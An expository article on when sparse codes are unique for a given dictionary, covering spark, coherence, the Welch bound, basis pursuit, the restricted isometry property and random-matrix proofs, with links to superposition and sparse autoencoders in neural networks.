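# When sparse codes are unique for typical dictionaries: restricted isometry, phase transitions and neural network features

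## Sparse codes, dictionaries and the worst-case limit on uniqueness

Sparse coding describes a vector as a weighted sum of a few directions chosen from a much larger set. The idea comes from signal processing. A musical recording needs few terms when the set consists of sinusoids, and an image with sharp edges needs few when it consists of wavelets (short, localised waves). A signal with both kinds of structure needs both sets to keep its description short. The combined set has more directions than the space has dimensions, so every vector has many descriptions. The mathematical question is when a vector has only one short description.

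Some notation fixes the problem. The vector is h, with d coordinates. The stock is a *dictionary* W, a matrix with d rows and n columns, where n is larger than d; its columns w₁, …, wₙ all have length one and go by the name of *atoms*. A *code* for h is a list x of n coefficients with

h = Wx = x₁w₁ + … + xₙwₙ,

and the *support* of the code is the set of positions where x is not zero. A code is k-sparse if at most k of its coefficients differ from zero. Linear algebra alone cannot single out a code. Because W has more columns than rows, some nonzero list z satisfies Wz = 0, and x + tz then reproduces h for every number t.

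### Three colours in a plane

Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate the difficulty with colour. They represent red, green and blue by n = 3 unit vectors in d = 2 dimensions, (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. They store a colour as the sum of these vectors weighted by its red, green and blue content. A dark red with contents (1/3, 0, 0) is stored as the point (1/3, 0). So is a medium salmon with contents (1, 2/3, 2/3), because its green and blue together cancel two thirds of its red. The colour therefore can't be recovered from the point alone.

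The three atoms sum to zero, so the codes for a given point differ only by an equal amount added to all three contents. For dark red they are (1/3 + t, t, t). If contents must be nonnegative and at most two of the three colours can be present, the smallest content must be zero. This fixes t, so every point of the plane has a single code. The restriction excludes salmon and white, which need all three colours. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three directions for the extreme case. Equal amounts of all three give the zero vector, so no decoder can distinguish the fully active pattern (white) from the empty one (black).

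If coefficients may be negative, the point (1/3, 0) has a second code with only two active atoms, minus one third of green and minus one third of blue. Uniqueness then holds only for codes with one active atom. The general theory allows coefficients of either sign, so its figures are more cautious.

The same problem arises in neural networks, where h is the vector of a layer's activations. The question took its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data. When features of the input were rarely active, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions, along overlapping directions. The paper calls this *superposition*. Reading the features back means recovering x from h = Wx.

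Uniqueness can mean two things in that setting. *Code uniqueness* means that only one sparse code x fits when W and h are known. *Dictionary uniqueness* means that a large collection of vectors h determines the atoms of W. A researcher studying a trained network needs both, because W is unknown. Researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that learns a candidate dictionary from recorded activations. Shi and colleagues treat reading a feature's value and identifying its direction (up to order, sign and scale) as claims that need separate evidence, and they point out that the values can be decodable while the dictionary stays undetermined. For example, if two features always occur together in a fixed proportion, the activations contain only their combined direction. More data cannot separate the two, although someone who knew W could still read off both values.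 Spark, coherence and basis pursuit, discussed below, all assume that W is known.

### Spark

For a known dictionary, a single number settles when codes collide. Donoho and Elad (2003), in *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization*, named it the *spark*: the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. In the colour example any two atoms are independent and all three are dependent, so the spark is 3. The criterion is that every k-sparse code is the only k-sparse code for its vector exactly when

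spark(W) > 2k.

To prove this, suppose first that the spark exceeds 2k and that two k-sparse codes x and y give the same vector. Then W(x − y) = 0, and x − y has at most 2k nonzero entries. Any set of at most 2k atoms is independent, so x = y. Conversely, if the spark is 2k or less, some nonzero z with at most 2k nonzero entries satisfies Wz = 0. Its support can be split into two parts of at most k positions each. Let x equal z on one part and y equal −z on the other, with both zero elsewhere. Both codes are k-sparse, and since x − y = z, they differ but Wx = Wy. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) sets both directions as an exercise.

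The forward direction also provides a way to confirm that a code is the sparsest, as Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) stress in their review, *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*. If a code has fewer than spark(W)/2 active atoms, every other code for the same signal has more than spark(W)/2, so no further search is needed, however the code was found. Error-correcting codes rest on the same logic. The analogue of spark, computed in arithmetic modulo q, gives the minimum distance of the code, and a receiver can correct any number of errors below half of it.

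The spark is hard to compute because it requires a search through subsets of atoms. Uniqueness at k = 17 requires that no 34 atoms be linearly dependent, and checking this directly for a dictionary of 16,384 atoms would involve roughly 10¹⁰⁵ subsets.

### Coherence and the square-root limit

Pairs of atoms are far easier to check than large subsets. The *coherence* μ of a dictionary is the largest absolute inner product between two different atoms, and it bounds the spark from below. Suppose p atoms are dependent, so that c₁w₁ + … + c_p w_p = 0, and number them so that c₁ is the largest coefficient in absolute value. An inner product with w₁ gives

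|c₁| ≤ μ(|c₂| + … + |c_p|) ≤ (p − 1)μ|c₁|,

and hence p ≥ 1 + 1/μ. No smaller set of atoms can be dependent. Together with the spark criterion, this makes every k-sparse code unique whenever

k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

The colour atoms have μ = 1/2, so the right-hand side is 1.5 and the condition guarantees uniqueness for k = 1. This is the correct limit when contents may be negative.

How low can the coherence go? Put all the inner products into one n by n matrix, G = WᵀW. Its diagonal holds n ones, so its eigenvalues sum to n. At most d of them are nonzero, which forces the sum of their squares, equal to the sum of all squared entries of G, to be at least n²/d. Subtract the n ones on the diagonal and divide the rest among the n(n − 1) other entries: the average squared overlap is at least (n − d)/(d(n − 1)). The largest overlap cannot lie below the average, so

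μ ≥ √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

This is the *Welch bound*. Equality holds only for an *equiangular tight frame*, a dictionary in which every pair of atoms has the same absolute overlap and WWᵀ is a multiple of the identity. The three colour atoms form such a frame, and the bound for d = 2 and n = 3 is 1/2.

When n is much larger than d, the bound is close to 1/√d, so the coherence condition can certify uniqueness only for codes with at most about √d/2 active atoms, whatever the dictionary. This is the *square-root limit*, which Bandeira and colleagues call the square-root bottleneck.

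For some dictionaries, the coherence limit is close to the largest k at which every code is unique. One example, with d = 1,024, combines the 1,024 coordinate vectors with the columns of a Hadamard matrix, which has entries ±1 and orthogonal columns, scaled here to unit length. Every coordinate vector overlaps every Hadamard column by exactly 1/32, so the coherence condition guarantees uniqueness up to k = 16. In the standard construction of the Hadamard matrix, however, there are 32 coordinate vectors whose sum equals the sum of 32 Hadamard columns. That vector has two codes with 32 active atoms each, so no proof can guarantee uniqueness for every code at k = 32 in this dictionary.

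### Basis pursuit

A unique sparsest code is of little use to someone who cannot find it. The direct search for the code with the fewest nonzero coefficients is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. The classical alternative, the code with the smallest sum of squares, is easy to compute and always unique, but it spreads the coefficients out: for the dark red point it returns (2/9, −1/9, −1/9), with all three colours active. *Basis pursuit* instead picks, among all codes that reproduce h, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values, the ℓ1 norm:

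minimise |x₁| + … + |xₙ| subject to Wx = h.

This is a linear program that standard software can solve. For the dark red point, the candidates (1/3 + t, t, t) have absolute values summing to |1/3 + t| + 2|t|, which is smallest at t = 0. Basis pursuit therefore returns dark red, whose sum is 1/3, compared with 7/3 for salmon.

Bruckstein and colleagues prove that basis pursuit finds the sparsest code whenever k < (1 + 1/μ)/2, the same condition that guarantees uniqueness. The proof bounds how concentrated a nonzero list z with Wz = 0 can be. Taking the inner product with wᵢ, as before, shows that |zᵢ| is at most μ times the sum of the other absolute values, so no entry holds more than a fraction μ/(1 + μ) of the total. Any k entries therefore hold at most kμ/(1 + μ) of the total, which is less than half exactly when the coherence condition holds. In that case, adding z to a k-sparse code x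 raises the ℓ1 norm, because the entries of z outside the support of x add more to the norm than the entries inside can subtract. They obtain the same threshold for orthogonal matching pursuit, a greedy method that picks one atom at a time.

### 16,384 atoms in 1,024 dimensions

A fixed pair of sizes makes the theorems comparable: d = 1,024 and n = 16,384, sixteen atoms for every dimension. The Welch bound gives

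μ ≥ √(15,360 / (1,024 × 16,383)) ≈ 0.0303,

so 1/μ is at most 33.05, and (1 + 33.05)/2 = 17.02 certifies k = 17. The margin is very thin, since k = 17 needs a coherence below 1/33, or 0.03030, and the bound stands at 0.03026. A dictionary of exactly this shape that attains the bound may not exist, so 17 is a ceiling on what the coherence condition could certify for any design. One well-known design comes within one of it. Bandeira and colleagues describe *mutually unbiased bases*, sets of orthonormal bases in which vectors from different bases always overlap by exactly 1/√d. Over the complex numbers large families of them exist when d is a power of a prime, as 1,024 is, and sixteen such bases make up the 16,384 atoms. Their coherence is 1/32 and the condition certifies k = 16.

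A random dictionary does much worse. If W has independent Gaussian entries and its columns are rescaled to unit length, the inner product of two atoms is approximately normal, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d = 1/32, about 0.031. Among about 134 million pairs, the largest inner product is about 5.8 standard deviations from zero, so the coherence is about 0.18. Then (1 + 1/0.18)/2 ≈ 3.3, and the condition guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 3.

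The gap between 17 and 3 comes entirely from rare pairs with large overlaps. A typical overlap in the Gaussian dictionary is 0.031, almost the same as the Welch bound. Certifying k = 4 requires a coherence below 1/7, or 0.143, and only about 600 of the 134 million pairs are expected to exceed that. The gap remains as d grows. According to Bruckstein and colleagues, the coherence of a random dictionary is typically proportional to √(log(dn)/d), which exceeds the Welch bound by a logarithmic factor, so the certified k falls short of √d by the same factor.

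The argument behind basis pursuit is pessimistic in the same way. With μ = 0.18, a single entry of a list z with Wz = 0 may hold up to 15 per cent of the list's total absolute value, so any three entries together hold less than half, but four might not. An entry can reach 15 per cent only if its atom has the maximum overlap with every other atom in the combination and all the signs line up. In a Gaussian dictionary, very few pairs come near the maximum overlap, and the signs are effectively random.

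Simple counting gives a much larger upper limit than coherence does. Any 1,025 vectors in 1,024 dimensions are dependent, so the spark is at most 1,025, and no dictionary of this shape can make every k-sparse code unique beyond k = 512. Gaussian dictionaries have spark 1,025 with probability one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for suitable dictionaries, a single thresholded linear map can recover most supports of size on the order of d/log n. The coherence condition guarantees uniqueness only up to k = 3 for the Gaussian dictionary and k = 17 for the best possible one. The remaining questions are how far above these coherence limits uniqueness extends, for which codes, and how much of that range a practical method such as basis pursuit can reach.

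## Unique codes for almost every signal

For the Gaussian dictionary with d = 1,024 and n = 16,384, linear algebra shows that codes can be unique with many more active atoms than coherence allows, provided that h is known exactly and the search for the code has no time limit. Every code with up to 512 active atoms is unique, and so is almost every code with up to 1,023. Neither result measures how closely a different code can approximate h.

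### Why a Gaussian dictionary has full spark

A dictionary has *full spark* if every set of d atoms is linearly independent, so that its spark takes the largest possible value, d + 1. Baron, Duarte and colleagues (2009), in *Distributed Compressive Sensing*, a paper on signals recorded by several sensors, prove that Gaussian matrices are invertible by growing a determinant one row and one column at a time. Take any d atoms, and suppose that the block in their first m − 1 rows and columns has a nonzero determinant D. Add one more row and column, and call the new corner entry ω. The larger determinant is then

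ωD + C,

where C does not depend on ω. It vanishes only if ω equals the single number −C/D, and a Gaussian entry independent of C and D takes that exact value with probability zero. The first block is one Gaussian entry, which is nonzero with probability one, so after d steps the whole determinant is nonzero with probability one.

In the example, there are more than 10¹⁶⁶¹ ways to choose 1,024 atoms. Each choice is linearly dependent with probability zero, and since there are finitely many choices, the probability that any of them is dependent is also zero. Rescaling the atoms to unit length does not affect their linear independence. The spark is therefore 1,025 with probability one, and every code with k ≤ d/2 = 512 is unique.

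Gaussian entries are not essential, because a determinant is a polynomial in the matrix entries, and a polynomial that is not identically zero vanishes only on a set of measure zero. *Full Spark Frames in the Orbit of a Representation* (2019) applies this argument to dictionaries with far less randomness, whose atoms are all transformed copies of one vector. In *Full Spark Frames* (2011), Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon show that every tight frame has full-spark tight frames arbitrarily close to it. Structured matrices can still lack full spark. For example, keeping only the first and third rows of the 4 by 4 Fourier matrix makes its first and third columns identical, which reduces the spark to 2. Alexeev and colleagues also prove that testing a given matrix for full spark is NP-hard under randomised reductions, so an efficient test that could confirm it for a particular dictionary, such as one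 taken from a trained network, is unlikely to exist.

### From d/2 to d − 1

With 513 active atoms, some vectors have two codes. To see how rare these vectors are, fix a full-spark dictionary and a support S of k atoms, where k ≤ d − 1. The span of S has k dimensions. Let T be another support of at most k atoms, at least one of them outside S. That atom and the atoms of S number at most d, so they are independent, and the atom does not lie in the span of S. The span of T is therefore not contained in the span of S. Since the span of T has at most k dimensions, the two spans intersect in a space of fewer than k dimensions.

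There are only finitely many other supports, and finitely many lower-dimensional slices cannot fill a k-dimensional space. If the coefficients on S come from a distribution with a density, they lie outside all the slices with probability one, and the code is the only one with at most k nonzero coefficients. In the example, this holds up to k = 1,023. At k = 1,024, uniqueness fails for every vector, because any 1,024 atoms span the whole space and so every vector has a code on each of the 10¹⁶⁶¹ supports.

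The slices grow with k. A signal whose code uses all k atoms can have another k-sparse code only if S and T together contain more than d atoms, in which case their spans share 2k − d dimensions. With d = 1,024, the exceptional coefficients fill 2 of 513 dimensions at k = 513 and 1,022 of 1,023 at k = 1,023.

Four atoms in three dimensions make the picture concrete. Take the three coordinate vectors w₁, w₂, w₃ and the diagonal w₄ = (1, 1, 1)/√3. Any three of them are independent, so the spark is 4 and only codes with one active atom are always unique. Each pair of atoms spans a plane, and two different planes meet in a line. The planes of {w₁, w₂} and {w₁, w₃} meet along w₁ itself, where only one atom is active. The planes of {w₁, w₂} and {w₃, w₄} meet along the line through (1, 1, 0), and here there are two genuine codes:

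w₁ + w₂ = √3 w₄ − w₃.

Every other point of the first plane has only one code with at most two active atoms. The remaining exceptions are two lines of this kind, through (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1).

Baron and colleagues state the result in terms of measurements. For a k-sparse signal, d = k + 1 random measurements suffice, while d = k measurements fail except in pathological cases. They fix the code first, then draw the Gaussian matrix independently of it. In the proof, they reserve the last coordinate of h as a test. For each candidate support, the first d − 1 coordinates allow at most one code. If that code differs from the true one, it passes the test only if the last row of W is orthogonal to their difference. The last row is independent of the others, so this has probability zero. Baron and colleagues credit similar results to Venkataramani and Bresler.

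In *Optimal Phase Transitions in Compressed Sensing*, Wu and Verdú (2011) reach the same limit through information theory. In their model, each of the n coefficients is zero with probability 1 − γ and otherwise comes from a continuous distribution, so about γn atoms are active. As n grows, some linear map into d dimensions allows recovery with an error probability that tends to zero if d/n exceeds γ, but none does if d/n is below γ. With d/n = 1/16, the limit is again 1,024 active atoms. Nonlinear maps do no better if the decoder must be Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most a constant times the change in its input.

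### Exceptions of measure zero

"Almost every" refers to coefficients with a continuous distribution, but in practice coefficients may depend on one another. In the four-atom example, for any two of the three coordinate atoms, the codes that fail to be unique are exactly those with equal coefficients. If every feature were either off or on at the same strength, every two-feature signal from those atoms would be one of these exceptions.

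The dimension count does not need random supports, because it covers every support of a full-spark dictionary separately. Bandeira and colleagues point out that uniformly random supports are hard to justify as a model of natural images, whose large wavelet coefficients cluster along edges in tree-like patterns. Fixed ratios between coefficients are a bigger problem than structured supports, because they confine the codes to a lower-dimensional set, which may lie inside one of the slices.

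Whether it does depends on how the dictionary relates to the codes. A dictionary drawn at random, independently of a code, recovers that code with probability one, however structured the code is. In the example, a small random tilt of w₄ would move the exceptional lines away from equal coefficients. But training fits a network's feature directions to the same data that determine its codes, so a trained dictionary may not be independent of them.

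### All 2ⁿ on–off codes at once

If all coefficients are 0 or 1, then with probability one a Gaussian dictionary W gives a different vector h for each of the 2ⁿ possible codes, however many atoms are active. The difference z between two distinct codes is nonzero, with entries −1, 0 or 1, so the first coordinate of Wz is a normal variable with positive variance and equals zero with probability zero. There are only finitely many such differences, so with probability one Wz is nonzero for all of them. The argument uses only one row of W, so it works even for d = 1.

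The result agrees with the theorem of Wu and Verdú, in which the required d/n equals the weight of the continuous part of the coefficients' distribution. On–off codes have no continuous part, so the required ratio is zero. *Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2019) gives an algorithm for a related problem. If the coefficients belong to a known finite set and a rational-independence condition holds, the algorithm recovers them from the absolute value of a single random measurement. It takes polynomially many steps, but each step operates on exact real numbers.

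Exactness is what makes this possible. Distinguishing 2¹⁶³⁸⁴ codes by 1,024 coordinates requires an average of at least 16 bits from each coordinate. A result on controlled experiments measures how near two codes come. Turner, Meka and Rigollet (2019), in *Balancing Gaussian vectors in high dimension*, study the best division of n participants into two groups so that the groups match on d measured traits. This means choosing a sign for each of n Gaussian vectors so that the largest coordinate of the signed sum is as small as possible. When d is much smaller than n, that smallest value is close to

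√(πn/2) · 2^(−n/d)

for entries of variance one. For a fixed small ratio d/n they prove the same order of magnitude, with probability at least 99 per cent.

A choice of signs corresponds to an on–off code and its complement. For the example, the formula gives 160 × 2⁻¹⁶ ≈ 0.0024, or about 0.00008 once the atoms are scaled to length close to one. The two codes disagree about all 16,384 features, yet their vectors, each about 90 long, differ by less than 0.0001 in every coordinate. Half-precision numbers between 2 and 4 are spaced about 0.002 apart, roughly 25 times the 0.00008 difference, so rounding or noise can make the two vectors indistinguishable. Such a pair exists, but finding it is harder. The polynomial-time algorithm of Turner and colleagues covers only d up to the order of √(log n).

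Sparsity restores a margin between the vectors that different codes produce. In a Gaussian dictionary with atoms of length about one, the expected number of pairs of on–off codes whose vectors are closer than a given distance follows from the number of pairs and the chi-squared distribution. For codes with 256 active atoms, this expected number falls below one for distances under about 1. For codes with 512, the threshold is about 0.2, while the vectors are about 23 long.

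The dictionary's entries matter too. The lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) use random 0/1 entries and show that 3 log₂(N) rows suffice to separate N on–off codes with high probability. With 1,024 rows, this covers all codes with exactly 33 active atoms. Because the entries are integers, the vectors for any two of these codes differ by at least 1 in some coordinate, or about 0.04 after rescaling the atoms to unit length.

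### How close rivals come with real coefficients

With real coefficients, two codes with different supports can give nearly the same vector h because they differ only in an atom with a tiny coefficient, such as one billionth. Ivanitskiy and colleagues restrict their codes to 0 and 1 because small nonzero entries would make recovering the support infeasible. Two codes can also give nearly the same vector when every active coefficient is large. Let w be an atom outside the support, at distance r from the span of the k active atoms, so that w equals c₁w₁ + … + c_k w_k up to an error of length r. Adding w to the code with coefficient t and subtracting tcᵢ from each active coefficient xᵢ moves h by only |t|r. Choosing t = xⱼ/cⱼ for some nonzero cⱼ removes atom j, so the new code still has at most k active atoms.

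In a Gaussian dictionary, a typical distance r is √((d − k)/d). The table gives the smallest r expected among all unused atoms for a typical support, and a sensitivity bound from Wu and Verdú. A suitable decoder magnifies an error in h by at most this bound, up to a constant that depends on the scaling of W.

| Active atoms k | Distance from the span to the nearest unused atom | Bound on error magnification |
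|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.78 | 78 |
| 512 | 0.62 | 2,300 |
| 768 | 0.42 | 11 million |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 10⁷¹ |
| 1,023 | 0.0000026 | 10¹⁶⁶⁷ |

At k = 1,023, almost every code is unique, yet replacing one atom with another changes h by only a few millionths of the new coefficient. The distances in the table cover only single-atom swaps, and codes that differ in more atoms can be even closer. Two disjoint supports of 512 atoms together form a square Gaussian matrix, which typically shrinks some coefficient vector of length one to a vector of length about 0.0005. Codes at k = 512 are therefore all unique, but some pairs produce nearly the same h. Alexeev and colleagues likewise point out that full spark makes the submatrices invertible but they may still be badly conditioned.

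The last column of the table is an upper bound, and the best decoder may do much better. Wu and Verdú leave open whether the magnification must grow exponentially as k approaches d. For random codes and Gaussian noise, they prove that the best estimator keeps the mean squared error within a fixed multiple of the noise variance whenever d/n exceeds γ. The limit k < d therefore still holds on average when there is noise, although the multiple may be very large near the limit.

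Stronger stability guarantees require more dimensions. Suppose the recovery error must stay within a constant times the noise, plus a constant times the distance from the true code to the nearest k-sparse one. Barg, Mazumdar and Wang (2013), in *Random Subdictionaries and Coherence Conditions for Sparse Signal Recovery*, cite the result that any method then needs d to be at least of order k log(n/k), whereas exact uniqueness for a given code needs only k + 1. Gaussian matrices match that order. The proof uses the restricted isometry constant δ_k, which measures how much W can shrink or stretch a k-sparse code, instead of checking only whether columns are independent.

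## The restricted isometry property and why random matrices have it

Full spark rules out exact coincidences between sparse codes, but two different codes can still give nearly the same vector. A guarantee that survives small errors has to limit how far W can shrink the difference between two codes. Candès and Tao introduced a constant that measures this. Write ‖x‖ for the ordinary length of a list, the square root of its sum of squares. The *restricted isometry constant* δ_k is the smallest number for which

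(1 − δ_k)‖x‖² ≤ ‖Wx‖² ≤ (1 + δ_k)‖x‖²

holds for every k-sparse code x. A dictionary has the *restricted isometry property* of order k when δ_k is below 1, or below whatever smaller value a theorem requires.

### One number for all supports

For a support S of k atoms, let W_S be the d by k matrix with those atoms as columns. For nonzero codes x on S, the ratio ‖Wx‖²/‖x‖² ranges from the smallest to the largest eigenvalue of W_SᵀW_S, and these eigenvalues are the squared singular values of W_S. So δ_k is the largest distance from 1 among these eigenvalues, taken over all supports of size k.

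For the three colour atoms, δ₁ = 0 because each has length one. Each pair has inner product −1/2, so its Gram matrix has eigenvalues 1/2 and 3/2, which gives δ₂ = 1/2. The Gram matrix of all three has eigenvalues 0, 3/2 and 3/2, so δ₃ = 1. The zero eigenvalue occurs because the three atoms are linearly dependent.

For any dictionary with unit-length atoms, δ₂ equals the coherence μ, and δ_k is at most (k − 1)μ. This bound doesn't help beyond the square-root limit, because it ignores cancellation among the overlaps. Bandeira and colleagues note that checking δ_k for a given matrix is NP-hard in general, so the useful results concern random matrices.

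### Uniqueness with a margin

The difference between two k-sparse codes x and y is 2k-sparse, so

‖Wx − Wy‖² ≥ (1 − δ_2k)‖x − y‖².

If δ_2k is below 1, different k-sparse codes therefore give different vectors, and codes that are far apart give vectors that are far apart. Suppose we observe h with an error of length at most ε and find a k-sparse code y that fits the observation to within ε. Then Wx and Wy differ by at most 2ε, so y lies within 2ε/√(1 − δ_2k) of the true code x.

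Only the lower bound in the definition matters for uniqueness. Multiplying W by a constant changes δ_2k but not which codes are unique, and any dictionary with spark above 2k can be rescaled so that δ_2k < 1. The constant therefore adds information beyond the spark condition only through how far it falls below 1.

### When basis pursuit is exact

In the coherence proof, basis pursuit was exact because any k entries of a nonzero z with Wz = 0 held less than half of its total absolute value. Bandeira and colleagues prove that this also holds whenever δ_2k < 1/3. They sort the entries of z by absolute value, largest first, and cut them into blocks of k. Because Wz = 0, the image of the first block cancels the sum of the images of the others. But W nearly preserves right angles. If x and x′ are k-sparse with no common atoms, the inner product of Wx and Wx′ is at most δ_2k‖x‖‖x′‖. The later blocks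 can therefore cancel the first only if their norms are large. Their norms are limited, because no entry of a block exceeds the average size of the entries in the block before it. Together, these bounds limit the first block to a share δ_2k/(1 − δ_2k) of the total absolute value, which is less than half when δ_2k < 1/3.

Later proofs allowed larger constants. Candès (2008), in *The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing*, proved that δ_2k < √2 − 1 ≈ 0.414 suffices. His theorem also covers codes that are only approximately sparse. For these, the total absolute error of basis pursuit is at most a constant times the total absolute value of the coefficients outside the k largest. Cai and Zhang (2014) proved that δ_2k < 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 suffices. No larger constant works, because some dictionaries would then satisfy the condition while basis pursuit still fails on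 a k-sparse code. The colour atoms, with δ₂ = 1/2, meet the 2014 condition for k = 1 but not the 2008 one.

The sharp constant has a short proof that replaces the blocks by an average. Suppose basis pursuit fails for some k-sparse code. Then there is a nonzero z with Wz = 0 whose k largest entries in absolute value make up at least half of the sum of the absolute values of all its entries. Write z = a + v, where a contains those k entries and v the remaining ones, with zeros elsewhere, and scale z so that ‖a‖ = 1. Let α be the average absolute value of the k entries in a. Then no entry of v exceeds α in absolute value, and the absolute values in v add up to at most kα.

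The lists that obey both limits form a polytope. Each of its corners has k entries equal to α or −α and zeros elsewhere, so v is a weighted average of k-sparse corners u₁, u₂, and so on. Every corner has squared length kα², which is at most ‖a‖² = 1. Now compare two families of 2k-sparse codes,

(√2 − 1)a − uᵢ and (√2 + 1)a + uᵢ.

Since Wv = −Wa, expanding the squares shows that the weighted average of the squared length after applying W is the same for both families: ‖Wa‖² plus the average of ‖Wuᵢ‖². Before applying W, the squared lengths are 3 − 2√2 + kα² and 3 + 2√2 + kα². The dictionary must therefore stretch the short codes or shrink the long ones until the averages agree, and this requires

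δ_2k ≥ 4√2/(6 + 2kα²) ≥ 1/√2.

A dictionary with δ_2k below 1/√2 has no such z, so basis pursuit is exact for all its k-sparse codes.

### The proof for random matrices

*A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices* (Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues, 2008) gives the standard proof that random matrices have small restricted isometry constants. It shows that, with high probability, a random matrix nearly preserves the length of one fixed code, then of all codes on one support, then of all codes on every support of a given size.

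Let W have independent Gaussian entries with mean zero and variance 1/d, so that its atoms have length close to one. For a fixed code x, the average of ‖Wx‖² is exactly ‖x‖², and large deviations are rare:

P( |‖Wx‖² − ‖x‖²| ≥ ε‖x‖² ) ≤ 2e^(−c₀(ε)d), with c₀(ε) = ε²/4 − ε³/6.

With d = 1,024, the chance that the squared length of one code changes by half or more is below 10⁻¹⁸. The same inequality holds when the entries are ±1/√d with equal probability, and also when two thirds of them are zero and the rest are ±√(3/d).

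A single support carries infinitely many codes, and the inequality covers only finitely many at a time. Baraniuk and colleagues therefore choose a finite *net*, a set of unit-length codes on S such that every unit-length code on S lies within δ/4 of one of them. At most (12/δ)^k points are enough. With high probability W changes the squared length of every net point by at most a factor of 1 ± δ/2. To pass from the net to all codes, let 1 + A be the largest factor by which W stretches any code on S. Any unit-length x is a net point plus a remainder of length at most δ/4, and W stretches the remainder by at most 1 + A as well. So

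1 + A ≤ 1 + δ/2 + (1 + A)δ/4,

which gives A ≤ δ. Subtracting the remainder instead of adding it shows that W shrinks no code on S below 1 − δ times its length. (These bounds apply to lengths rather than squared lengths, which affects only the constants.) One support fails with probability at most 2(12/δ)^k e^(−c₀(δ/2)d).

There are at most (en/k)^k supports of size k. Adding up their failure probabilities, a step known as the union bound, gives a total of at most

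2 exp( −c₀(δ/2)d + k[ln(en/k) + ln(12/δ)] ).

The first term in the exponent grows with d, while the second comes from the union bound over every support and every net point. The bound on the failure probability is tiny once d exceeds a constant times k log(n/k). Equivalently, k can be as large as a constant times d/log(n/k), which is proportional to d when the ratio d/n is fixed. The coherence limit grows only like √d.

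The net argument also works when the d coordinate vectors are appended to a Gaussian dictionary, as Davenport, Laska and colleagues (2009) show in *A Simple Proof that Random Matrices are Democratic*. Deleting a coordinate of h is equivalent to projecting out the corresponding coordinate vector, so a Gaussian dictionary keeps its restricted isometry property after an adversary deletes any D coordinates of h, provided that d is of order (k + D) log((n + d)/(k + D)).

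### Why the logarithm is necessary

A packing argument shows that a margin holding for every code requires the factor log(n/k), which uniqueness for almost every code does not need. By a standard counting lemma, there are at least (n/4k)^(k/2) codes with k entries equal to 1/√k and the rest 0, such that any two share at most half of their atoms. The difference between any two of these codes has at most 2k nonzero entries and length at least 1. If δ_2k ≤ 1/2, the dictionary maps them to vectors in d dimensions that lie at least √(1/2) apart and in a ball of radius √(3/2).

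A ball in d dimensions has room for only a limited number of points at that spacing, here at most (1 + 2√3)^d, or about 4.5^d. Comparing the two counts gives

d ≥ k ln(n/4k)/3,

roughly. No dictionary avoids this, whether random or designed.

Baraniuk and colleagues reach the same order through older results of Kashin, Garnaev and Gluskin on how small the intersection of a subspace with a high-dimensional body can be. For every matrix W, some z with Wz = 0 and entries whose absolute values sum to 1 has length at least of order √((log(n/d) + 1)/d). If W has the restricted isometry property of order k, every such z must be spread out, with length at most of order 1/√k. Both bounds can hold only if k is at most of order d/(log(n/d) + 1).

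### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma in both directions

The inequality for one code had already been used to prove the *Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma*. By this lemma, any p points, in a space of any dimension, can be mapped into a number of dimensions of order log(p)/ε² while preserving all squared pairwise distances to within a factor 1 ± ε. The usual proof applies the inequality to the difference between each pair of points and adds up the failure probabilities. Baraniuk and colleagues point out that the restricted isometry property follows if the points are the nets on all the supports. Any random matrix that satisfies the inequality therefore has the property. It also keeps the property when the signals are sparse in some other orthonormal basis, since the net can be built in that basis.

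The converse can fail for a fixed W. If W has more columns than rows, it sends some nonzero vectors to zero, so it maps two points that differ by such a vector to the same place, however small δ_k is. Krahmer and Ward (2018), in *New and improved Johnson-Lindenstrauss embeddings via the Restricted Isometry Property*, solve this by flipping the sign of each column at random. Given p points and a failure probability η, suppose W has restricted isometry constant at most ε/4 at an order of at least 40 ln(4p/η). Then, with probability above 1 − η, the matrix with flipped signs preserves the squared lengths of all p points to within a factor of 1 ± ε. For a thousand points and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the required order is 516.

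A Johnson–Lindenstrauss map nearly preserves the distances within a finite list of vectors, which need not be sparse, but in general nobody can reconstruct a vector from its image. The restricted isometry property instead covers the infinitely many vectors that are sufficiently sparse, and it lets basis pursuit reconstruct them from their images.

### Random rows of a Fourier matrix

Gaussian matrices are hard to use in practice because they have no structure to speed up multiplication and because physical instruments often determine the matrix. A magnetic resonance scanner, for example, records Fourier coefficients of an image. The natural random matrix there consists of d rescaled rows chosen at random from the n by n Fourier matrix. For n = 16,384 and d = 1,024, choosing each row takes 14 random bits, or about 14,000 in total, whereas a Gaussian matrix of that shape has 16.8 million independent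 entries.

The entries within a row are no longer independent, so the proof above does not apply. *The Restricted Isometry Property of Subsampled Fourier Matrices* (Haviv and Regev, 2015) lists the successive bounds on the number of rows, each up to a constant factor.

| Result | Rows sufficient for order k |
|---|---|
| Candès and Tao | k log⁶ n |
| Rudelson and Vershynin | k log² k · log(k log n) · log n |
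| Cheraghchi, Guruswami and Velingker | k log³ k · log n |
| Bourgain | k log k · log² n |
| Haviv and Regev | k log² k · log n |

They also cite a lower bound of order k log n, which leaves a gap of log² k. The logarithmic factors are large at realistic sizes. For n = 16,384, log⁶ n is about 835,000 with natural logarithms. At the same n and d = 1,024, Haviv and Regev's bound would allow k = 14 if its unknown constant were 1.

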